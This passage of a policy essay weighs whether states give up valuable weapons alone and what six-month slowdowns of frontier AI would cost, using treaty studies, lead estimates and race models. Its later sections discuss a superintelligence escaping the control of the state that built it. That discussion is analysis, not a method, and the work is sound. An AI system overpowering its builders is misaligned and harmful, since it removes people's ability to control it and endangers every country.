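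The depth of a renunciation, meaning how much of a weapon a state gives up, is separate from the weapon's value. The 1972 agreement covered some of the most valuable weapons in the world but required almost nothing of their owners. Two choices may therefore shape a list of renunciations, because governments decide which weapons to give up and how much of each. The American pledge on anti-satellite tests, for example, left the interceptors in place.

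The argument about enforcement also applies even more strongly to a state acting alone, which faces no agreed punishment for changing its mind. If deep promises need strong enforcement, promises without any should be shallow, unless the government has stopped wanting the weapon. Downs and colleagues allowed for that exception, since they thought changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement together. South Africa's decision to give up its bombs fits the exception well, because the threat they were built to deter had receded.

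### Do commitments screen or constrain?

If states promise only what suits them, a promise might have no effect of its own. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) tested this on an obligation unrelated to weapons. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, states promise not to restrict payments abroad for things such as imports. She used yearly records from up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of the years observed, and other states in 76 per cent.

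Some of that gap must come from who signs. The Fund encourages countries to accept the obligation once they have lifted their restrictions. Among countries that went on to sign, the proportion with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in the last few years before they signed. Von Stein argued that comparing signatories with everyone else is like testing a drug by letting sick people take it and healthy people decline it. She used a statistical model that allows for unmeasured influences on both signing and behaviour, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and concluded that the obligation itself did little to constrain countries.

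Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a commitment can both attract governments that expect to keep it and hold them to it when circumstances change, if breaking it would be damaging. Even compliance that begins before signing may be an effect of the treaty, if governments are preparing to sign. Simmons had earlier estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, compared with 13 points in von Stein's model. Simmons and Hopkins attributed most of the difference to other modelling choices, especially the treatment of time, and argued that von Stein's estimator was unreliable.

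They preferred to pair each signatory with a non-signatory that had looked similar over the previous four years. This produced an effect of 24 points in the year after signing, though the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4 to 43. The method can't rule out an unmeasured difference within the pairs, which was von Stein's original worry, so the size of the effect remains doubtful. Both sides agreed, however, that states that sign differ from those that don't.

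Simmons and Hopkins found good partners for only 42 to 47 of 66 signatories, because most non-signatories were too different. The average signatory had an estimated 43 per cent chance of signing, given its circumstances, compared with 2 per cent for the average possible partner. A similar study of renunciation would have to pair each weapon that a state gave up with one of equal perceived value that a state kept. Such pairs might exist for germ weapons, but there may be no case of a state giving up a technology that it thought would decide its future security, and no statistical method can supply one.

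Whether renunciations constrain states is also a separate question from how often they happen. Finland left the mine treaty, while Norway stayed. Comparing the two gives some evidence of how long a renunciation lasts under pressure, allowing for Finland's much longer border with Russia, but it doesn't show how many states would have given up a weapon they needed in the first place.

### How much a count of zero rules out

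Suppose a careful historian did find the missing cases and reported that, in 20 decisions about high-value weapons, no state had given one up. It would be tempting to say that states never do. If the true rate is $p$ and the decisions are independent, the chance of seeing no renunciation in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5 per cent of the time is

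$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 cases, the upper limit is 13.9 per cent. So states might give up a prized weapon about one time in seven, and a historian with 20 cases could still have found no example. With 5 cases the limit is 45 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 cases. Accepting one counterexample among the 20 would raise the limit from 14 to 22 per cent, so the result is sensitive to how we classify a case like Gorbachev's.

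Real decisions are not independent either. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept nuclear weapons largely because the other did, and five states on or near Russia's border announced that they were leaving the mine treaty within two months of one another. Statisticians often handle such clusters by shrinking the sample:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of cases in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster, from 0 to 1. If the 20 decisions fell into four clusters of five and $\rho$ were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 7 independent decisions. The limit would then be roughly 36 per cent.

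The limit also depends on what counts as a case, which is unclear. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. If each state is one case, there are nine decisions to keep them and the limit is 28 per cent. If each year in which a state could have disarmed is a case, there are roughly 500, and the limit falls to 0.6 per cent a year. The two limits are closer than they look, because 0.6 per cent a year adds up to about 26 per cent over half a century. But governments don't reconsider every year whether to stay nuclear powers, so most of those 500 cases add very little evidence.

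Counting only today's nuclear powers also guarantees finding no cases of disarmament, since a state that disarmed is no longer among them. Counting every state that has built its own bomb would include South Africa. One can fairly exclude it because its bombs had lost their value by 1990, but only after checking whether the same was true of the states that kept theirs. Applying the test only to weapons that states gave up would make the argument circular again, which using evidence from before a decision is supposed to prevent.

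### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, thinks the historical record makes restraint look rarer than it is. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he lists dozens of technologies that states or companies delayed or abandoned, from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He argues that people remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, while a project cancelled at the planning stage leaves little or no record. Even when historians find a case where a government dropped a promising technology because of risk or cost, they tend to assume, wrongly in many cases, that it was never feasible and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it.

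That directly challenges the low-value explanation. One of his examples is American weather warfare. During the Vietnam War the US Air Force seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, hoping to lengthen the monsoon and wash out North Vietnam's supply roads. Maas says that treaties ended such programmes. But Historic Wings (2013) reports that the air force stopped two days after the *New York Times* exposed the operation on 3 July 1972. That month the US government renounced the hostile use of climate modification, even if it later proved feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Environmental Modification Convention*. The UN General Assembly did not send the treaty to governments until December 1976.

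The dates make this a better example of acting alone than Maas claimed. They need some caution, since Reade (2024) warns in *Perception-vs-Reality* that popular accounts of the operation contain many errors. It is less clear that the Americans gave up anything important. Historic Wings calls the operation an extraordinary success, but the US government conceded in its account of the treaty that such techniques had no major role in military planning.

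Maas also cites Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which was never built. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with its yield to the power of two-thirds, so a thousand 10-megaton bombs would devastate about ten times the area of Teller's single bomb with the same total yield. Teller's bomb would have had enormous absolute value but very little marginal value for a country that already had thousands of warheads.

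His most important example is that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. He is right, since only nine states have nuclear weapons now, and these are the clearest case of a high-value weapon. But the total includes programmes that governments only considered. Some of the governments also had an ally's nuclear protection as a substitute, South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure, and war and inspections ended Iraq's programme. Some of the remaining cases may be real renunciations of something valuable, but finding out would require examining each one using documents from before the decision.

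Missing cases could greatly change the rate of renunciation. If historians know of 100 decisions about valuable technologies, 2 of which ended in renunciation, the rate is 2 per cent. If another 10 renunciations left no trace, the true rate is 12 in 110, or about 11 per cent. But ideas that officials dropped because they were bad also go unrecorded, probably in much greater numbers, and these would add to the low-value row. Maas has shown that the rate is uncertain and given a reason to think it may be higher than it looks, but he has not shown that the missing cases were valuable ones. He also calls restraint over AI difficult, partly because the technologies that states abandoned unilaterally in the past often had no profitable uses during their development.

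### Looking for valuable technologies that people resisted

AI Impacts, a research group, has searched more deliberately for high-value cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. Every case therefore involves a technology that promised high value, whereas a list of banned weapons can include ones that did not. By October 2023 the group had investigated three cases, and *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives its estimates for them.

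| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments needed first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition, national politics and memorable accidents |
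| Challenge trials (infecting volunteers to test a vaccine) | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards slowed research |

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons. Social norms can be very strong when regulations back them. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers without permission might not survive the scandal. Regulators lean towards refusal because they take the blame if something they approve goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well. Scientists have unusual influence early on. Research on geoengineering was close to taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the silence, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Stopping deployment also slows development. American nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation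 and protest from about 1970 led companies to build fewer plants and gain less experience.

These cases refute the strongest claims of inevitability, such as one Cosmos Institute quotes, that hard physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed which technologies humanity will develop. Countries that differ mainly in their politics, such as France and Italy, have made opposite choices about nuclear power for decades.

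The AI Impacts cases are weaker evidence about what a state will do when it stands to lose. The biggest doubt, according to AI Impacts, is who could have captured the value. A vaccine that arrives a month sooner is worth a great deal to the world, but Pfizer would have sold about as many doses either way. In the decision rule, $M$ may have been small for the people deciding, even though society's loss was huge. An ethics board loses almost nothing by saying no. The losses were also in money and health, not military security. Italy's decision to close its reactors did not make any rival army more dangerous. AI Impacts includes weapons only in a list of plausible cases that it has not investigated.

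Researchers looked for cases of resistance by brainstorming, asking colleagues and reading, and then chose promising examples. This is a sensible way to learn how resistance works, but it can't show whether people resist one valuable technology in ten or one in a thousand, because nobody counted the ones that people adopted without resistance.

### What the weapons record can still teach

A biased sample can be good evidence about how something works. A doctor who sees only mild cases of a disease can learn how it spreads, but can't estimate how often it kills. Similarly, the record of low-value weapons shows in detail how governments decide on a renunciation and announce it, and how others believe or evade it, but it can't be used to estimate how often states give up valuable technologies.

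Some of those lessons should apply more strongly as a weapon's value rises. The CIA held on to germs and toxins that most of the government considered nearly useless, and an agency told to stop something it thought vital would have more reason to disobey. If officials evade limits on moderately useful weapons, as Soviet and Syrian officials did, a government that renounces a highly valuable one will need more control over its own officials.

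A state that gives up a high-value technology should also find it harder to convince its rivals that it has done so. The United States had an obvious reason to give up germ weapons, yet its remaining defensive research looked suspicious to the Soviet Union. A rival that knows how much a technology is worth will find an announcement of restraint even less plausible, and will want evidence that is hard to fake, such as destroyed factories.

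Other lessons may not carry over at all. Nixon could decide what to do about germ weapons within six months partly because few people in Washington had much to lose. Where a technology has many owners and defenders, the same procedure might produce a long fight or no decision. The drafting problem, by contrast, has little to do with value. Any government that renounces a technology with unclear boundaries will immediately face something like the trouble Nixon had over toxins.

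## How much would a state lose by slowing frontier AI alone?

A government deciding whether to slow frontier AI needs to know the marginal value of what it would forgo, given everything else it has. That value depends on how much of its AI work it would stop. People who argue about slowing AI tend to take its value for granted, which would put AI among the technologies for which the weapons record offers the least evidence, but the benefits of AI as a whole are its absolute value rather than its marginal value.

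### Abandoning, pausing and delaying

A government could abandon frontier AI, switching off the systems already in use and ending work on new ones. It could let people keep today's models but indefinitely pause work on stronger ones. Or it could delay new systems by some months and then resume the old pace. Only abandonment would give up the benefits that AI already brings, so those benefits are not an argument against a short delay.

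Suppose the AI systems a country uses today are worth 100 units a year, and new systems steadily raise this annual value by 60 units every year. These invented numbers give the following totals over two years.

| Policy | Value received | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 320 | 0 |
| Six-month delay | 267.5 | 52.5 |
| Indefinite pause | 200 | 120 |
| Abandonment | 0 | 320 |

The loss from the delay is about a sixth of the loss from abandonment. The figure for abandonment, 320 units over two years, assumes that nobody can use another country's models. If people could freely use a foreign model four months behind the best, they would lose 20 units a year, or 40 over the two years.

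Slowing AI would also cost money, so $C$ (the cost saved) would be negative in the decision rule unless slower development prevented some expensive accidents.

### What frontier AI earns

Sales are the clearest sign that customers value the technology. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the annual recurring revenue of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, at more than $65 billion. This figure projects recent sales over a full year and is an outside analyst's unaudited estimate.

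Investors have also bet heavily on continued growth. After the heads of several AI companies backed a slowdown in September 2026, shares in chip makers including Micron, Intel and AMD fell by up to 7 per cent, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Share prices can recover quickly, but the fall suggests investors expected a slowdown to reduce demand for chips. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on American competition with China.

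None of these figures measures how much more people produce with AI. If a firm spends a million dollars on AI and its output stays the same, the AI company's revenue rises but the country is no richer. Anthropic does give one figure for output. It says that the makers of the Firefox web browser, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month of 2026 as in an average month of 2025. This is a company's claim about its own product, in a kind of work that suits AI unusually well. A count of fixes doesn't show how much harder the browser is to attack, and it is even weaker evidence of productivity in the rest of the economy.

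During a six-month delay, companies could keep selling their existing models, so most of their current revenue would continue. They would lose growth, and possibly customers, if foreign competitors released better models in the meantime.

### What soldiers and hackers gain

Government spending helped to show how little American officials valued germ weapons in 1969, but defence contracts probably understate what officials expect from AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite the US government's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which have a ceiling of $200 million. Even if that ceiling applies to each company separately, the total is at most $800 million, or about 1 per cent of Anthropic's estimated annual revenue. However, the awards date from 2025, and armed forces can get AI through other contractors. A government can also let private investors pay for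 a technology it means to use later.

Evidence of use in the field is thinner. Anthropic says that China's armed forces already buy commercial Chinese AI and have deployed DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in people believing this. If the claim is true, it shows that AI has absolute military value but weakens the case that an army needs the newest systems, because DeepSeek's models trail the best American ones. Anthropic would reply that a government could field a new capability within weeks, so even a short lead might matter.

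Cyberattack is the military use that outsiders have measured best. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on separate hacking tasks of varying difficulty and on simulated networks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, were among the largest jumps in ability since AISI began testing in 2023. The simulated networks have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded target.

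But attackers can do a lot without the newest models. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. According to Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, this worked for six Firefox releases and cost roughly $1,000 per release.

### Substitutes for the newest systems

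GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can run or modify it. Open-weight models are the most obvious substitute for the closed models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep on their own computers. Cloutier and colleagues think that GLM-5.3 and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

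They can also be far cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Customers who still pay for closed models may be getting better performance on hard tasks, or they may trust the company or want to avoid the trouble of switching.

A country that stopped developing AI could use these models too, but it would depend on foreign developers to keep publishing them. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private. The country's own older models would be a safer substitute, but they would fall further behind each month.

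### How long a lead lasts

Researchers measure how far open models trail closed ones by finding when closed models passed an open model's score. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Among closed models, GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November, so Kimi trailed by about five months.

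| Estimate | Ability measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure is an average since January 2026. Over the same period, the average gap in scores was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so open models have been catching up on its tests. But AISI warns that this trend doesn't predict whether they will match the jumps of April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed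 American models.

The true gap in general ability may also be larger than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also notes that tests could overstate the gap, because people who test open models on another company's servers may get a degraded version.

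The gap between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because both countries have closed models and laboratories may have better systems than the ones they release. Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months" and says that tighter export controls and a crackdown on copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It bases this mainly on computing power, citing an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading chip maker, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The longer lead is a forecast by a company that is lobbying for those controls, and the measured gaps are much shorter.

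All these estimates describe rivals following a leader that keeps advancing. One way to follow is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Claude and GPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If copying accounts for much of China's speed, Chinese progress would slow once there was nothing newer to copy. A rival four months behind might not then overtake a leader that stopped for five months.

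### A six-month slowdown

Let $L_0$ be the leader's present lead, measured in months of normal progress, and $T$ the length of the slowdown. Let $s$ be the leader's speed during the slowdown and $r$ the rival's, each as a fraction of normal speed. The lead at the end is

$$L_1 = L_0 + (s - r)\,T$$

Suppose the leader builds nothing new for six months, so $T$ is 6 and $s$ is 0. It keeps using its existing systems, and afterwards both sides go back to normal speed. A negative number in the table means the rival is ahead.

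| Lead at the start | Rival keeps full speed | Rival drops to half speed | Rival stops too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 months | 6 | 9 | 12 |

With a lead of four months, the leader stays ahead only if the rival's speed falls below two-thirds of normal, which might happen if the rival relied heavily on copying. With a lead of twelve months, the leader stays ahead in every case. If the LessWrong analysis is right that the lead is nearly eight months, the leader would finish almost two months ahead of a rival that never slowed. A leader who worked at half speed for a year would also lose six months to such a rival.

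Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar calculation in an interview with ChinaTalk. He accepted that China would overtake the United States if US laws slowed American companies down. But he suggested that if export controls created a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months of it making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. His plan depends on a lead several times longer than those Epoch AI and AISI have measured.

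The formula leaves out at least one effect that could make a delay more harmful. Developers increasingly use AI to build better AI, so a state that falls behind might then progress more slowly, and a two-month lag could grow to six months. On the other hand, a larger supply of chips might let the leader catch up faster than it normally progresses.

How much security a state loses by falling behind depends on both the length of the lag and what the models are used for. A hospital or a bank would hardly be affected by using a model two months behind the best. The lag matters more for computer security, because defenders with the strongest models can look for weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. AISI calls this a preparation time, and the leader would lose it if a rival moved ahead. The loss would be enormous only if two months of sole access to a new system were enough to permanently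 decide the contest between the two states.

### Could a lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner complete dominance over states without it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear even those. They compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

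Patell and Guest call the more extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, which they define as the ability to get one's way across every form of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. They doubt that this is possible, citing Coates, Mitre and colleagues, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who argue that the leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. That would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough.

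A calculation with invented numbers shows how hard those conditions are to meet. Suppose the victim has 300 warheads, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all of them is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need about a 99.98 per cent chance of stopping each one.

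Believers in a decisive advantage can fairly object to the assumption of independence, because a cyberattack that paralysed the victim's command system might stop every warhead at once. But the attacker would be risking its own cities on a method never tried against a real enemy, and the victim could prepare by keeping simple backup systems. Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would overcome these obstacles, since none exists yet.

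Katzke and Futerman (2025) agree in *The Manhattan Trap* that the advantage would be decisive only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. They add that the advantage might not appear at all if AI spread gradually through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. In that case, a delay of a few months would be much less dangerous.

Nuclear weapons could replace germ weapons, but they can only partly replace AI. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal can probably still deter an invasion if it falls behind in AI, so AI adds little to its chances of survival unless AI can give a rival a decisive advantage. But nuclear threats are not a credible response to stolen secrets, hacked power stations or a lost battle over another country's territory. Frontier AI could help a state substantially with those dangers even if it never gives anyone a decisive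 advantage.

Slowing down can also make a leading state safer if its rivals fear that it will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest point out that rivals might attack a state to stop it from getting such an advantage, even if the advantage was never technically possible. Experts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Where the danger is real, slowing down would give rivals less reason to strike early, so $R$, the security effect of their responses, could be positive for the leader.

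A mere promise would do less to reassure them. In Patell and Guest's simplest model, a state that would gain $V_D$ by exploiting its advantage keeps a promise of restraint only if breaking it would cost at least as much, so that

$$m \geq V_D$$

where $m$ is the penalty. If dominance is worth 100 and a broken promise costs 10 in lost reputation, rivals should expect an ambitious state to promise restraint and then break its word. A delay puts off the day when the state could exploit anything, but it reassures rivals only if they can see that it is real.

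### What American and Chinese leaders have said

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies and governments to slow the technology down together. President Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins." He later called the warnings a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, was less absolute, writing that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down by itself and stop pretending it needed permission.

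On 26 September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He accused those who wanted brakes of trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that superintelligence had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government would not allow anything to "control or stifle" it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

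Trump's statements suggest that he values the lead itself very highly, but they don't show that he has weighed a delay of a few months. If the United States really is far ahead, it can absorb a short delay more easily, as the twelve-month row of the table illustrates, so his estimate of the lead weakens his case against slowing. His argument is stronger if the lead is small, or if he considers any reduction in it a loss.

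Leaders also exaggerate in public. No private papers on AI like those from 1969 are available, but what a government is willing to sacrifice is partial evidence of what it believes. Days before the summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule for data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. They would need a licence before letting certain foreign customers, above all Chinese companies, use advanced American chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. A government that gives up sales and annoys five friendly countries to keep chips from a rival probably believes what it says about the chips' importance.

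Chinese leaders have talked more about safety. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called on the United States and China to deal with security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July he had said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He did not offer to slow Chinese development in either statement, and a country that is behind has a reason to want the country ahead to share.

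A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. Beijing was hostile partly because Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with a request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips" to China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Export controls lengthen the American lead and so reduce how much the United States would lose by delaying, but they also make China less likely to answer an American slowdown with one of its own.

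## Does the value of AI make the weapons precedents inapplicable?

An obvious reply to anyone who cites Nixon's decision as a model for AI is that germ weapons were nearly useless to him and frontier AI is not. Written out, the argument runs:

1. States give up alone only what they can spare.
2. No leading state can spare frontier AI.
3. So the weapons precedents do not apply to frontier AI.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises, which instead imply that no leading state will give up frontier AI alone. The evidence for the first premise comes from the weapons record, so anyone who makes this prediction is applying the precedents to AI. A critic cannot call the precedents both discouraging and uninformative, because if the selection effect makes the record a poor guide to valuable technologies, it weakens the prediction as much as it weakens the hope that a state will give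 up AI alone.

The first premise is also too strong. Gorbachev gave up tanks that had some military value. The evidence better supports the claim that states are less likely to give up a weapon the more they value it. With that change, the argument shows at most that a leading state is unlikely to give up frontier AI unilaterally.

The second premise is ambiguous, because a state that could not spare AI altogether might still be able to spare six months of progress.

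Governments have not always acted as if they needed every advantage in AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that the United States and China have not adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed its survival depended on AI would probably not sell its main rival the means to build it. But Rendall and colleagues conclude only that Washington has not raced consistently, and governments can be slow to recognize a technology's value.

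### Why AI is harder to spare than germs

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Between 1868 and 1936 the European powers signed agreements on bullets, gas, aircraft, submarines and warships, but none was meant to stop the spread of chemistry or engines. They argue that a rule of "no AI" would be like nineteenth-century states promising not to industrialise. They consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, though they think states could agree to limit some uses.

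They were writing about agreements, but the comparison also matters for a state acting alone. In 1969 germ weapons had one main use, killing populations, and nuclear missiles could do it faster. A general-purpose technology has thousands of uses, so no single substitute can replace it. Its boundaries are also hard to define. Nixon had trouble deciding whether toxins counted as germ weapons, and a government that renounced "AI" would have the same trouble with much of its software.

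The comparison with electricity is a good reason to think that no leading state will do without AI. It is a weaker reason to think that none can wait six months for a better model, because a country that postpones its next power station keeps the electricity it has.

Another argument is that repeating what Meselson told the Senate about germ weapons would not be enough to make a government give up autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In 1969 scientists could persuade officials that germ weapons would never be of much use, because a disease takes days to develop whatever the attacker wants. It would be harder to persuade anyone of this about autonomous weapons, because people design every part of them, and when one fails, its engineers can say that the next version will work. Autonomous weapons also don't arouse the disgust that germs do, and some people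 find them impressive.

This is a good argument against expecting a weapon's low value to last. A government that gives up a clumsy weapon today may want it back in five years, as several of Russia's neighbours wanted their mines back. But it is a weaker argument against waiting for the weapon to improve. If engineers can repair a fault within a year, a state that waits gives up only a year's use of a faulty weapon, which may be a small loss.

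Lamberth and Scharre think it is sometimes easier to ban a weapon before armies rely on it. They also warn that many armed forces already see AI as "game-changing", although their spending may fall well short of their talk. Since perceived value is what matters, exaggerated expectations could make AI hard to give up even before it is very useful.

### A system that its owner cannot control

A very powerful weapon may not be worth having if its owner cannot control it. In 1969 the National Security Council staff objected that nobody could be confident of confining germs to their target. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, makes a related argument about superintelligence. Those who want to race to build it believe it could defeat a great power's armed forces, but a system able to do that could also defeat the state that built it. The paper takes no position on how likely people are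 to lose control of such a system.

They add that the same belief makes a loss of control more likely. A system would gain a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene. Engineers would then have little time to develop ways to control it, and a race would draw money and people away from that work.

In the decision rule, this danger counts toward what a state avoids by holding back ($C$), not toward the security it loses ($M$). A state could therefore value superintelligence enormously and still decide not to build it. The premise that no state can spare frontier AI concerns only $M$.

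However, germs and superintelligence differ in who suffers from an accident. When the United States destroyed its anthrax, it removed the risk of an American leak regardless of what the Soviet Union did, and the leak at Sverdlovsk killed nobody in America. An uncontrolled superintelligence could harm every country, whichever one built it. A state that holds back alone removes only its own contribution to the danger, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

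An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how this could push a cautious government into building. Suppose the United States puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent if it builds superintelligence. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, despite the 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent.

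That chance is fixed in the example. But if Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, an American halt would lower it, though perhaps not by enough.

Katzke and Futerman don't conclude that the race is inevitable. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in the paper gives these payoffs only if the first number in each cell belongs to the state choosing the column.) If $q$ is the chance that the rival holds back, a state should do the same when

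$$10q > 2q + (1-q)$$

This holds when $q$ is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. If holding back together were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. So the worse both sides think a race would be, the less they need to trust each other. But a state that is sure its rival will race should race too, so the argument supports an agreement well but gives little support for acting alone.

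It also depends on leaders believing in the danger. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen evidence of it. Others may believe in the danger and race anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks and his co-authors, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

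Even leaders who fear superintelligence may want the systems that come before it. Suppose the next general model would bring a state 20 units of benefit, and losing control of it would do 1,000 units of harm. An official who puts the chance of losing control at 1 per cent expects 10 units of harm and wants the model, while one who puts it at 5 per cent expects 50 and doesn't. Two well-informed officials could easily disagree by that much about AI, whereas in 1969 nearly every agency agreed that biological weapons had little use.

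Katzke and Futerman hope that states can separate a dangerous superintelligence project from useful AI. They expect such a project to need the very largest data centres and to be distinguishable from most civilian AI. This may become true, but at present companies build one improved general model after another and sell many of them. A state that stopped short of superintelligence might have to give up a useful product too, without knowing in advance which model would be dangerous.

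### When a state would stop while its rival continued

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a state should pause even if its rival keeps racing. In their model, a racing state that wins has an 85 per cent chance of keeping control of its superintelligence, while a state that pauses takes full precautions but builds more slowly. The benefit of winning safely counts as 1. If $K$ is the cost of losing control on the same scale, a state should pause alone when

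$$K \geq \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,\ell - 1$$

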